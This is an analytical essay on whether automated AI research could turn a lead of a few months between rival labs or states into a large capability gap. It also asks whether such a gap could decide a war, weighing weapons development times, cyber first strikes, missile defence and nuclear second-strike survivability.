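Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the loop was already strong enough to keep accelerating by itself, using the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure ability. The index rises by about 6.5 points when software efficiency grows 2.7-fold. In recent years research effort and efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so a 2.7-fold rise in effort produces about a 2.7-fold rise in efficiency. For the loop to sustain itself, a 6.5-point gain would have to raise research effort 2.7-fold, or about 15% per point.

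They then estimated the actual gain per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which is below the threshold. Passing the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

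Cunningham and colleagues thought the fourfold figure was probably too high, which strengthens the case that the loop was not yet self-sustaining. But 9% is an average over more than a year in which AI went from a minor help to a major one, and the latest points were probably worth more than the first. In a 2026 note for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, Whitfill and Cunningham called the calculation very loose and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

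The loop could also pass the threshold and then fall back below it. AI may be excellent at improving one part of the training process but poor at improving another, which would then limit the overall pace. Some parts also have little room to improve. If the code that runs on the chips already reaches 50% of its possible efficiency, research can at most double its efficiency.

### What the AI companies report

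In *When AI Builds Itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported that the code each of the company's engineers added per day had grown about eightfold since 2024. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, a news article about the report, Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's code, up from under 5% before the company previewed its coding tool.

If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI reduces it to nothing, the researcher gets through only twice as much work, so writing eight times as much code does not make research eight times faster. Thomas Kwa argued in METR's *Notes* that, on standard economic assumptions, the eightfold figure implies that coding agents alone had more than doubled the productivity of Anthropic's researchers. That estimate is for individual researchers, who still had to share a limited supply of chips, so research as a whole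 may have sped up less.

Favaro and Clark also compared AI with human researchers at choosing the next step in a research project, which is closer to the skill people expect to be hardest to automate. Claude models from 2025 made the better choice half the time. Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

OpenAI's figures are consistent with this. In July 2026 it said that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding work had grown a hundredfold in six months. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* estimated in November that OpenAI's agents had completed, without help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. The agents completed 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI has not automated its research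 if its agents fail at more than half of such short tasks, but few of its rivals would expect the success rate to level off after doubling in seven months.

Companies chose these measures themselves, and the independent ones also have flaws. METR found that most tests of AI on research tasks have no human scores for comparison, or only have scores from people who worked for 8 or 40 hours. Many of the tasks are also textbook exercises, so an AI could do well on them without being able to improve an algorithm that experts have been refining for years.

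In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd judged in 2026 that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress a great deal. Test scores can accelerate for other reasons. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four measures of ability had sped up around the time developers introduced reasoning models, a human-devised change in method that has models work through a problem at length before they answer. The fourth, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

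### Faster progress in prediction

The most striking evidence comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, late November 2026), which measures how well OpenAI's models predict unseen text. The error in these predictions, called the pretraining loss, shows how much a model has learned before developers train it further to reason or follow instructions. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies use this loss as a common measure for safety limits.

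*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year from February 2026, about seven times faster.

This might be the start of a software explosion, or it might be OpenAI catching up. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, pointed out that OpenAI had reportedly failed for two years to train larger base models. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that ended those failures in about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems and had plenty of spare chips to apply a backlog of ordinary human ideas. If so, the fall in loss should slow again in 2027 as the backlog runs out, whereas a feedback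 loop should keep it going or make it steeper.

A sevenfold change in loss also does not mean a sevenfold change in ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Most of the difference came from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. So models were improving quickly during the years when the loss hardly moved. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own loss curve on 4 December, notes that the measure does not account for reinforcement learning.

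The broader indices of ability show no break like the one in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reported that METR researchers offered a hypothesis for this mismatch on 5 December, which is that models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Until someone explains the mismatch, the loss data are stronger evidence of a sudden improvement in OpenAI's pretraining than of AI having caused it.

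### Forecasts, and the case that people set the pace

Forecasters have nevertheless moved their predicted dates earlier. In a METR survey from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which combines chips and software efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predictions, gave 8%. In May 2026 Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

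The AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* assumed large research speed-ups, updated its forecasts on 10 November 2026. Everyone who wrote the update now expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down by a lot. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one lab, so the forecast is uncertain partly because it is unclear what the companies' figures mean. In February, Kwa simplified an earlier version of the group's model to eight parameters and got 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. The two models are related but their forecasts are about five years apart, which shows how much the results depend on the inputs.

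On the same day as the AI Futures update, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they argue that AI will affect the world only as fast as people and organisations change, and they do not assume that automated research will lead to superintelligence.

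This is compatible with a high r. An AI company can use a better algorithm as soon as it has one, without waiting for hospitals, ministries or armies to reorganise. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan mainly dispute the step from better AI to greater power. A leader whose institutions adapt slowly could gain years of AI progress but have little added power when the follower catches up.

They also see a widening gap between how well AI does on tasks with answers that a computer can check and how well it does on open-ended ones. Cunningham and colleagues likewise think AI is more likely to accelerate first in a narrow set of skills, such as programming and mathematics, because a system can practise those without waiting for results from the outside world. Much of AI research depends on these skills, so the loop could run fast on them alone. The leader would then pull years ahead in software, and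 perhaps in hacking, while its lead in running a factory or planning a campaign stayed at a few months.

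## Converting months of lead into a capability gap

A follower who travels the leader's path L months later is always where the leader was L months ago. The gap between them is therefore the progress the leader has made in the last L months:

capability gap = L × the leader's average research speed-up over the last L months

The answer comes out in months of progress at the old pace.

| Calendar lead | No speed-up | 3 times | 10 times | 100 times |
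|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | 3 months | 10 months | 8.3 years |
| 3 months | 3 months | 9 months | 2.5 years | 25 years |
| 6 months | 6 months | 1.5 years | 5 years | 50 years |
| 12 months | 1 year | 3 years | 10 years | 100 years |
| 24 months | 2 years | 6 years | 20 years | 200 years |

The last column is close to a theoretical limit. Davidson and colleagues thought AI progress could conceivably run a hundred times faster than it recently has, with effective compute doubling every day or so. They also estimated, very roughly, that software could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. Effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year, so 12 orders of magnitude is about 12 years of progress at the recent pace. Five entries in the table exceed 12 years, so software alone could not produce those gaps.

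The formula uses an average because a speed-up takes time to have its full effect. If the leader's research sped up tenfold only a month ago, a three-month lead amounts to 10 + 1 + 1 = 12 months of progress, and it will take another two months to reach 30.

A large capability gap doesn't require an intelligence explosion. Ord (2026) noted in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a steady tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year, even if research never accelerated again. If research does keep accelerating, a constant lead in months becomes a growing capability gap, which the number of months alone doesn't show. Suppose the leader's AI improves by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. A follower who stays exactly one month behind finds the leader 10% better, then 20%, then 30%.

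Even this simple multiplication can go wrong. Kokotajlo argued that a country 30 years ahead during the Industrial Revolution could have taken over the world, then divided those 30 years by a speed-up of 10 to 100 to get his range of 0.3 to 3 years. In his scenario, the leading project is six months ahead, which he equated with 15 to 150 years. But with a speed-up of 10 to 100, six months is equivalent to only 5 to 50 years, and the low end is far short of the 30 he started from.

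### Three months, counted in doublings

Doublings of software efficiency show more clearly what acceleration does to a lead. The inputs in this example are illustrative.

If software efficiency doubles every six months, a three-month lead is half a doubling, so the leader's software is about 1.4 (2^0.5) times as efficient as the follower's. The ratio stays at 1.4 as long as the doubling time stays at six months.

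Now suppose the leader automates its research, the first doubling takes one month, and the returns parameter r is 2. Each doubling then takes 0.71 times as long as the one before, and the first six take

1 + 0.71 + 0.50 + 0.35 + 0.25 + 0.18 = 2.99 months

When the follower starts automating its own research, three months after the leader, the leader has completed six doublings and its software is 2^6, or 64, times as efficient. Six doublings would have taken three years at the old pace, so progress over those three months averaged 12 times that pace.

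Both inputs are at the fast end of what modellers expect, though neither is outlandish. An r of 2 is the top of Eth and Davidson's adjusted range. The one-month doubling matches a 2023 estimate by Davidson that the blog Astral Codex Ten quoted. He guessed that once AI could do all the work, doubling software efficiency would take about 4 million researcher-years, and developers could run 100 million AI researchers. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about two weeks, but Davidson put the doubling time at roughly a month.

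*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) derives a slower path from historical estimates for three fields of AI research. After full automation, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. At the start of this path, a three-month lead amounts to about 0.6 of a doubling, or a 1.5-fold gap, which is hardly more than it would be without acceleration. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as today. The previous three months then contain nearly four doublings, so the same lead amounts to a gap of about 14-fold. On this path, a short lead becomes valuable only if it lasts into the second year.

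These smooth curves also leave out the time it takes to train a model. Ord calls the time for one pass through the feedback loop the generation time. If each generation takes three months and the follower is one month behind, the leader is one generation ahead for one month in every three and level for the other two. The formula gives the average gap over those three months. Developers can improve prompts, tools and fine-tuning between big training runs, so the real steps would be less abrupt, but a lead much shorter than a generation may be worth very little most of the time.

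### What happens at the ceiling

The doublings in the r = 2 example must soon stop or at least slow down. However many there are, they would all fit into 3.4 months, and the fortieth would take about four seconds.

Ord thinks the generation time would probably reach a floor first. Progress would then stop accelerating and continue at a fast but steady rate until it approached some limit and levelled off. For a follower who stays L months behind, the gap would start small, widen while the leader accelerated, hold steady at a high ratio, and then close.

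As an example of the closing stage, suppose software efficiency can double only ten more times, roughly a thousandfold improvement. This resembles a scenario that Davidson and colleagues found fairly plausible, in which a fast software explosion slows after about three orders of magnitude. The leader starts its takeoff in month 0 and the follower in month 3. For both, r = 2 and the first doubling takes one month. Before takeoff, each doubles its efficiency every six months.

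| Month | Leader's doublings | Follower's doublings | Leader's software compared with follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 1.4 times as efficient |
| 1 | 1 | −0.3 | 2.5 times |
| 2 | 2.5 | −0.2 | 6.5 times |
| 2.99 | 6 | 0 | 64 times |
| 3.31 | 10 (ceiling) | 0.3 | 850 times |
| 4 | 10 | 1 | 510 times |
| 5 | 10 | 2.5 | 180 times |
| 6 | 10 | 6.1 | 15 times |
| 6.31 | 10 | 10 (ceiling) | Equal |

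The gap is widest when the leader reaches the ceiling, and it closes three months later, when the follower gets there too. The gap exceeds a hundredfold for a little over two months. The follower goes through the same acceleration as the leader did, so most of the catching up happens in the last few weeks. Unless the leader uses its advantage before the gap closes, or finds a way to hold the follower back, it ends up with the same software as the follower.

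In this example, the capability gap peaks at about 110 times with a one-month lead and about 1,400 times with a six-month lead. Going from one month to three makes the peak eight times higher, but going from three to six less than doubles it, because the leader finishes its takeoff in 3.3 months and then stops improving. Extending the lead beyond that point mainly makes the peak last longer.

In practice, progress would probably slow instead of stopping, as software neared its limits and r fell below 1. If the leader dropped back to one doubling every six months, the gap would shrink to the original 1.4 times once the follower had also passed through the period of fast progress.

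The two sides may also stop improving at different levels of capability. Ord lists several limits that could end an intelligence explosion well before any limit of intelligence itself, including the available training data, the basic design of the algorithms, and flaws in the AI that started the process. Two projects that began with different designs could reach different limits, and then the gap between them would not close when expected. Any difference in chips would also remain after the software was equal.

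### When the follower is slower, later or well informed

The analysis so far assumes that the follower repeats the leader's path exactly. A real follower might have fewer chips, automate its research later, or learn from the leader, and each of these would change the calendar lead itself.

The lead grows if the follower has fewer chips. Suppose the follower has a seventh of the leader's computing power, about the ratio between China and the United States. If research output is proportional to the number of AI researchers each side can run, every doubling takes the follower seven times as long. The ten doublings that took the leader 3.3 months would then take the follower 23. Starting three months late, the follower would reach the ceiling in month 26, almost two years after the leader.

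That is the harshest case. AI researchers would often duplicate each other's work, so the smaller workforce would fall behind by less than its size suggests. If seven times the workforce did only 2.6 times the research (the square root of seven), the follower would reach the ceiling in month 12, and the lead would grow to about eight months. Davidson and colleagues expected this effect to favour whoever owns the most chips and starts with the best algorithms.

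Chips might matter even more for running experiments than for running AI researchers. If researchers are as poor a substitute for computing power as one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates implies, a follower with a seventh of the chips would be badly held back, but the leader's own speed-up would also be smaller and would probably not become a software explosion.

A follower may also be slow to automate its research. If it automates in month 12 instead of month 3, and continues at the old pace until then, the gap peaks at about 1,000 times instead of 850. This is only slightly higher because the leader had almost finished by month 3. But the follower catches up in month 14 or 15 instead of month 6, which gives the leader eight or nine more months to use its advantage.

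Copying has the opposite effect. If every advance the leader makes reaches the follower within a month, by whatever route, the calendar lead can't be longer than a month. In month 2.99 of the example, the leader would be about 11 times ahead instead of 64.

The follower gains on the leader even without copying it if both draw on the same public research. The big mistake in Kokotajlo's 2019 argument, which he corrected in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), was to treat a lead in ideas that only the leader has as if it were a lead in time. If each project keeps all its ideas to itself, the two are like identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows, but the time between them stays the same. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is more like a strong wind pushing both cars.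 The distance still grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks a great deal.

For example, suppose the leader starts three months ahead, measured in progress at the old pace, and its research then becomes ten times faster. Nine-tenths of its new ideas are public, and the follower uses those but discovers nothing itself. The follower now needs only ten days, not three months, to reach the point where the leader started. After a year the leader has withheld 12 months' worth of ideas, so the gap has grown to 15 months of progress, but the follower could cover that in less than two months. If both sides had kept all their ideas secret, a three-month lead would have amounted to 30 months of progress at the old pace.

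The result is very sensitive to how much the leader discovers on its own. If its private share is 30% instead of 10%, the capability gap after a year is 39 months and the calendar lead is five and a half months, longer than at the start. Kokotajlo thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive advantage. The calculation overstates the leader's advantage, since a serious rival would make discoveries of its own. Still, it shows that the calendar lead can shrink while the capability gap grows, so a report that the follower is fewer months behind is hard to interpret.

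### Which input matters most

Changing one input of the 64-fold example at a time shows which inputs affect the answer most. Each row gives the gap when the follower starts its own takeoff.

| Change to the example | Leader's doublings by then | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None (lead of 3 months, first doubling 1 month, r = 2) | 6 | 64 times |
| r is 1.2 | 3.4 | 11 times |
| r is 1 | 3 | 8 times |
| r is 0.7 | 2.4 | 5 times |
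| Lead is 1.5 months | 1.7 | 3 times |
| First doubling takes 2 months | 1.7 | 3 times |

Halving the lead shrinks the capability gap exactly as much as making the first doubling take twice as long, because the gap depends on the ratio of the two. Either change shrinks the gap more than cutting r from 2 to 0.7, even though that cut turns an explosion into progress that slows down. But if the first doubling took two weeks, the leader would reach any ceiling before a follower three months behind had started.

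The returns parameter, r, matters more later. Once both sides are in takeoff, the gap stays at 8 times if r is 1, shrinks if r is 0.7, and keeps growing if r is 2 until the leader reaches a ceiling. Whether three months is a long lead therefore depends first on how long a doubling takes at the start, and only then on whether doublings get shorter.

Researchers know too little about the first of these, whose length depends partly on how fast software efficiency is already improving. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) found that the rate accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether a software explosion happens, more than all the model's other inputs together. No explosion occurred in simulations with the slowest fifth of rates, but one occurred in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

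### Efficiency is not ability, and neither is power

If the leader's software is 64 times as efficient as a rival's, the leader can run 64 times as many copies of an AI of a given ability as the rival can on the same chips. This does not necessarily make the leader 64 times stronger, and whether it even makes the leader 64 times better at research depends on what the copies can do.

Tadepalli's model distinguishes an AI's efficiency, which is how much research it does per unit of computing power on the tasks it can perform, from its capability, which is the share of research tasks it can perform at all. In the usual models of innovation, enough first-year computer science students would eventually outdo the inventor of GPT, which he finds implausible. In his model, people still have to do the tasks AI can't, and they become the bottleneck. Under his central assumption about how well one task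 can substitute for another, an AI that can do half of all research tasks can raise total research at most about sixfold, however many copies its owner runs. If it can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370-fold.

So 64 times the efficiency could be nearly worthless or enormously valuable, depending on how many tasks the leader's AI has mastered. An AI that can do every task but runs very inefficiently also gets little done, because each task uses too much of its owner's computing power. Tadepalli concludes that an explosion needs fast progress in both efficiency and the range of tasks AI can do, and finds that efficiency is more likely to fall short. Ord adds that even unlimited effective compute might not make today's kinds of AI systems good at work that nobody can score automatically.

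Turning AI ability into military power is a longer step still. Chan and colleagues think a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace, where software can act directly. They also warn that even AI better than people at everything might not speed up technology very much, because experiments take time and new materials need supply chains. The 25 years in the conversion table are years of AI progress. They would become 25 years of weapons development, the kind of gap that comparisons with the Gulf War assume, only if laboratories, factories and armies could keep up with the software. In the worked example, they would have about two months to do this before the follower was back within a factor of a hundred of the leader.

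## Judging whether a capability gap would win a war

Aschenbrenner's military argument in Situational Awareness starts with the 1991 Gulf War, which he uses to show the advantage of a 20 to 30 year lead in military technology. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had roughly as many troops, tanks and guns as Iraq, or fewer, although attackers normally want three to five times as many soldiers as an entrenched defender. The coalition still won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

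Aschenbrenner attributed the coalition's victory over Iraq in 1991 to guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, better sensors, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. Iraq could understand all of these technologies, so on his account a decisive advantage doesn't require a miracle weapon.

He argued that superintelligence would be like having billions of automated scientists and engineers, and could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. An army would go from horses and rifles to tanks, then to supersonic jets and nuclear missiles, then to stealth, with each step taking a couple of years. A lead of one, two or three years could then be as decisive as the coalition's lead over Iraq.

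One war is weak evidence, and Iraq was an easy opponent. It had no nuclear weapons, and its soldiers were worse trained as well as worse equipped. Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and national security at the Carnegie Endowment, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that the United States also had unquestioned technological dominance in Vietnam and over the Taliban, and lost both wars.

### What three months would be worth

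Even if the Gulf War is a fair guide, a decisive lead would have to produce a gap in military technology of 20 to 30 years, like the one between the armies in the Gulf. The gap is again the lead multiplied by the speed-up. A century of progress in a decade is ten times the old pace, so a lead of two to three years would produce that gap, while a lead of one year would produce a gap of only ten years. Aschenbrenner wrote "less than a decade", so the speed-up could be greater, but for a one-year lead to be enough, the century of progress would have to fit into three to five years.

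| Lead | Pace of military technology needed for a gap of 20 to 30 years |
|---|---|
| 3 years | 7 to 10 times the old pace |
| 2 years | 10 to 15 times |
| 1 year | 20 to 30 times |
| 6 months | 40 to 60 times |
| 3 months | 80 to 120 times |
| 1 month | 240 to 360 times |

If military technology advanced at ten times its old pace, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of earlier progress. Aschenbrenner thought the United States could fall behind in one or two technologies, such as stealth or hypersonic missiles, and make up for it with others, so a gap of two and a half years would hardly decide a war. A three-month lead would match the Gulf War gap of 20 to 30 years only if a century of military progress took 10 to 15 months.

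AI research might conceivably speed up that much for a while, but military technology probably can't, because so much of the work happens outside a computer.

### From a better model to a usable weapon

Engineers have to design and test a new weapon and factories have to make it in quantity, and then soldiers have to learn to use it and commanders have to work out what to do with it. According to the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, major American weapon programmes take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. The Pentagon has a faster route that should take five years, but some programmes have reached the end of it without producing anything troops could use.

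At 80 to 120 times the old pace, a 12-year programme would have to finish in five to eight weeks.

The 12-year average reflects peacetime bureaucracy as well as engineering, and a frightened government could move much faster. But even the Manhattan Project, one of the most intense weapons programmes in history, took about three years (1942 to 1945) to produce atomic bombs, which is twelve times as long as a three-month lead.

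AI could shorten design more than any other step. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) examines the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development made up 28% to 48% of their spending, and finance, legal work, compliance and business development another 21% to 22%. People do most of that work at desks, so AI could take over much of it. Defence firms have even more paperwork, and an AI needs security clearance only once, however many copies of it work on the project.

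Testing is harder to shorten. GAO found that between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programmes that took the Pentagon's faster route started with technologies that weren't ready. Simulations can catch many faults before anyone builds a prototype, but engineers still have to fly a new missile and, if it fails, change it and fly it again.

People would still have to turn an AI's advances into military power, as the political scientist James Fearon argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Suppose an AI works out how to make drone swarms highly effective in combat. A government would still have to set up factories and supply chains, and the armed forces would then face thousands of further decisions about how to use the swarms, made by people and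 departments that want different things. Drones that fly themselves would need fewer trained operators, but commanders would still have to decide how far to trust them.

The slow steps limit how much AI can speed up weapons development. As an invented example, suppose a 12-year programme spends six years on design and paperwork and six on everything else, and AI makes the design and paperwork 100 times faster and the rest twice as fast. The programme would then take just over three years, about a quarter of the original time, so a three-month lead would be worth about a year of progress at the old pace. Armies can design one generation of a weapon while factories build the previous one, so progress could be somewhat faster. But designers who haven't seen how one generation performs have less to go on when they start the next.

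Delays don't shorten a lead if they are the same on both sides. If both countries take four years to turn a new model into a weapon, the leader gets the weapon four years late and still has it three months before the follower. What matters is the difference:

military lead = lead in AI + follower's time to field − leader's time to field

Three months is 5% of a five-year programme and about 2% of a 12-year one. In a contest over hardware, a follower whose procurement system fields weapons 5% faster than the leader's could therefore wipe out a three-month lead in AI, even on the Pentagon's fast route.

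Three months is also a short time to fight a war. In the Gulf War, the coalition spent over five months moving its forces to the region, then bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before the 100-hour ground war.

### If AI also builds the factories

Production would be less of an obstacle if AI could make industry grow explosively. *The industrial explosion*, from Forethought, describes three stages in which this might happen. First, AI tells human workers what to build and how, which the piece argues could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Then robots replace the workers, and the robots and their factories build more of both. With today's physical technology and full automation of mental work, the stock of robots and factories could double about once a year. In the last stage, nanotechnology, tiny machines assemble almost any structure that physics allows.

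Even if industry doubled every year, which would be extraordinarily fast by historical standards, a three-month lead would give a country only a small advantage. If two countries start with equal industries and one begins doubling three months before the other, it will have about 19% more factories. A one-year lead would give it twice as many, and a three-year lead eight times as many.

If the number of factories doubled every week, a leader three months ahead would be 13 doublings ahead, with about 8,000 times as many factories as the follower. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, considers the case for doubling times that short and the limits natural resources would set. At that speed, a lead of months could be overwhelming in production as well as in software. But the leader would first have to stay ahead through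 the earlier stages, which take years.

The country that builds human-level AI first might not stay ahead. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose that race and still win the race to industrial dominance. If industry doubles every year, a follower three months behind needs only 19% more industry at the start to draw level. This possibility is worth taking seriously because, according to Situational Awareness, China had built about as much new electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total.

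### Attacking before anyone builds anything

Aschenbrenner's claim about "mere months" therefore needs a reason other than the Gulf War comparison, and he gave one. He wrote that having the first superhuman systems might be enough even before anyone deployed them widely, because they could hack the rival's military and shut it down. He also raised the possibility of small drone swarms that threaten the rival's leaders and their families, and biological weapons that attack particular ethnic groups.

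Drones and pathogens require factories or laboratories, as well as testing. Hacking requires little except computers and a way into the target's systems, so the case that a lead of a few months would be decisive depends mostly on hacking.

RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Jim Mitre's testimony to the US Senate, lists the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon" as a separate problem from the slower shift in power that would follow as armed forces adopted AI at scale. His example is an AI so good at finding holes in an enemy's cyber defences that it could carry out a "splendid first cyber strike", an attack that leaves the enemy unable to strike back in cyberspace. Mitre said this could upset the military balance in important regions, which is a much smaller claim than complete dominance.

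Fearon is sceptical of most claims about AI and war, but he thought one side's conventional forces could gain a great deal, at least in the short run, if that side could find all the enemy's hidden intrusions in its own systems and at the same time disable the enemy's communications, surveillance and targeting. He didn't know whether this was realistic, or whether the enemy would find out beforehand. He thought that if both sides had such tools, war might even become slightly less likely, because neither side could be sure that its own systems would work when needed.

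The lead that matters for this kind of attack is the lead in hacking. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best closed models were six to seven months ahead of the best open-weight ones in this area. It is less certain how much that lead would help an attacker, because the victim can repair or replace hacked systems. The attacker has to use the time with forces it already has in place.

That could be enough to decide a limited war. Fearon gave the example of China disabling American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He was thinking of better missile targeting, but a cyberattack could do the same, and an American lead could likewise help Taiwan's defenders. If an invasion succeeds or fails within weeks, losing radar and radio for a few weeks might decide the outcome.

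Defenders can prepare for this without matching the leader's AI by disconnecting important systems, keeping spare means of communication, and using their own slightly older models to look for flaws. They can also organise their forces so that they lose less when a network goes down. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) summarises a RAND report which recommends that American forces use AI in ways that exploit large numbers, deception, cyber resilience and "mission command", which means letting junior officers act on their own judgement within a general plan.

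### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle to decisive victory. A country has a secure second strike if enough of its weapons would survive an attack to devastate the attacker. Even a much weaker country with this ability can make conquest suicidal. Fearon compared conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. He compared a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can win. According to Winter-Levy, the United States and South Korea together have an economy about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, but still can't make it do things it strongly opposes.

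Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence would overcome nuclear deterrence too. In Situational Awareness, he wrote that better sensors would find the quietest submarines and the trucks that carry mobile missiles. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would slip into enemy territory and sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He added that AI might discover something entirely new, such as a way to deactivate nuclear weapons remotely.

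Except for the last possibility, which nobody can assess, these methods need enormous amounts of hardware. Even a very successful intelligence explosion wouldn't produce billions of drones in its first three months, so these methods belong to the version of his argument that takes years.

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, made the case against him in Foreign Affairs in 2025 and expanded on it for 80,000 Hours. They described three ways to defeat a second strike: destroying all the enemy's weapons first, cutting the communications that carry its launch orders, or shooting down whatever it fires.

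#### Submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, so navies have to listen for them, but nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could help by combining faint signals from sonar, from instruments that detect a steel hull's effect on the Earth's magnetic field, and from satellites that look for a submarine's wake. The defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines underwater. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so the attacker would have to find every one of them.

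Russia and China also keep missiles on trucks that move between tunnels, bridges and other hiding places. AI may be more useful for finding these, since the United States probably has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read. Most public models of an attack on them assume the attacker bombards the whole area where a truck might be, so it would need fewer warheads if it could narrow that area. Lalwani pointed out that the defender can put netting over roads, build dummy launchers, or shoot down satellites in a crisis.

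Pimpale is more optimistic that an attacker could find the submarines and trucks. Pimpale noted that radar satellites can detect the wake of a moving submarine in some conditions, and that satellites with lasers can detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones could then follow them. The same radar satellites could track the trucks. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a radar constellation in 2028.

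All of this has to work at once, and nobody can rehearse it. Suppose an attacker must destroy 100 weapons or submarines and has a 99% chance with each. If the chances are independent, it has only a 37% chance of destroying all 100. To be 99% sure of destroying them all, it would need a 99.99% chance with each. Fearon doubted that even a superintelligent system could estimate such odds reliably, because the plan would depend on thousands of uncertain steps and there would be no data from real attempts.

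Edward Geist of RAND goes further and argues that if the enemy uses enough decoys, no computer may be able to combine the data from all those sensors. Winter-Levy wasn't sure he would go that far, and the case for deterrence doesn't depend on Geist being right, since an attacker who can solve the problem still can't test the solution. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports that Geist expects AI to improve deception so much that it becomes a "fog of war machine".

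#### Missile defence

An attacker with good missile defences would only have to destroy enough of its enemy's weapons that it could shoot down the rest. Pimpale argues in a longer analysis, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, that missile defence is what makes such a strike viable.

Missile defence is also the part that takes longest to build. Interceptors in orbit spend most of their time over the wrong part of the Earth, so *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on an online forum, estimates that reliably stopping a single North Korean missile would take more than 1,600 of them. Stopping several missiles launched together from the same place would take several times as many. The Trump administration estimates that building its Golden Dome defence system will take three years, which the essay calls generous, and a rival could build more missiles in that time.

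Pimpale answers that AI could change the relative costs. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the attacker has no such AI, the attacker spends more than the defender. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s.

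But a tenfold cut would only bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile. The example requires a hundredfold cut. The accounts of Rocket Lab and Firefly suggest that even a tenfold cut would be hard to achieve. If their research and office work became free, making and launching rockets would still take 31% to 51% of their current costs. For a tenfold saving, that remainder would also have to fall by two-thirds to four-fifths. Pimpale thinks much of that is possible, because parts are often expensive for reasons other than materials. An instrument that finds a satellite's orientation can cost over $100,000, although its components may be worth a few thousand.

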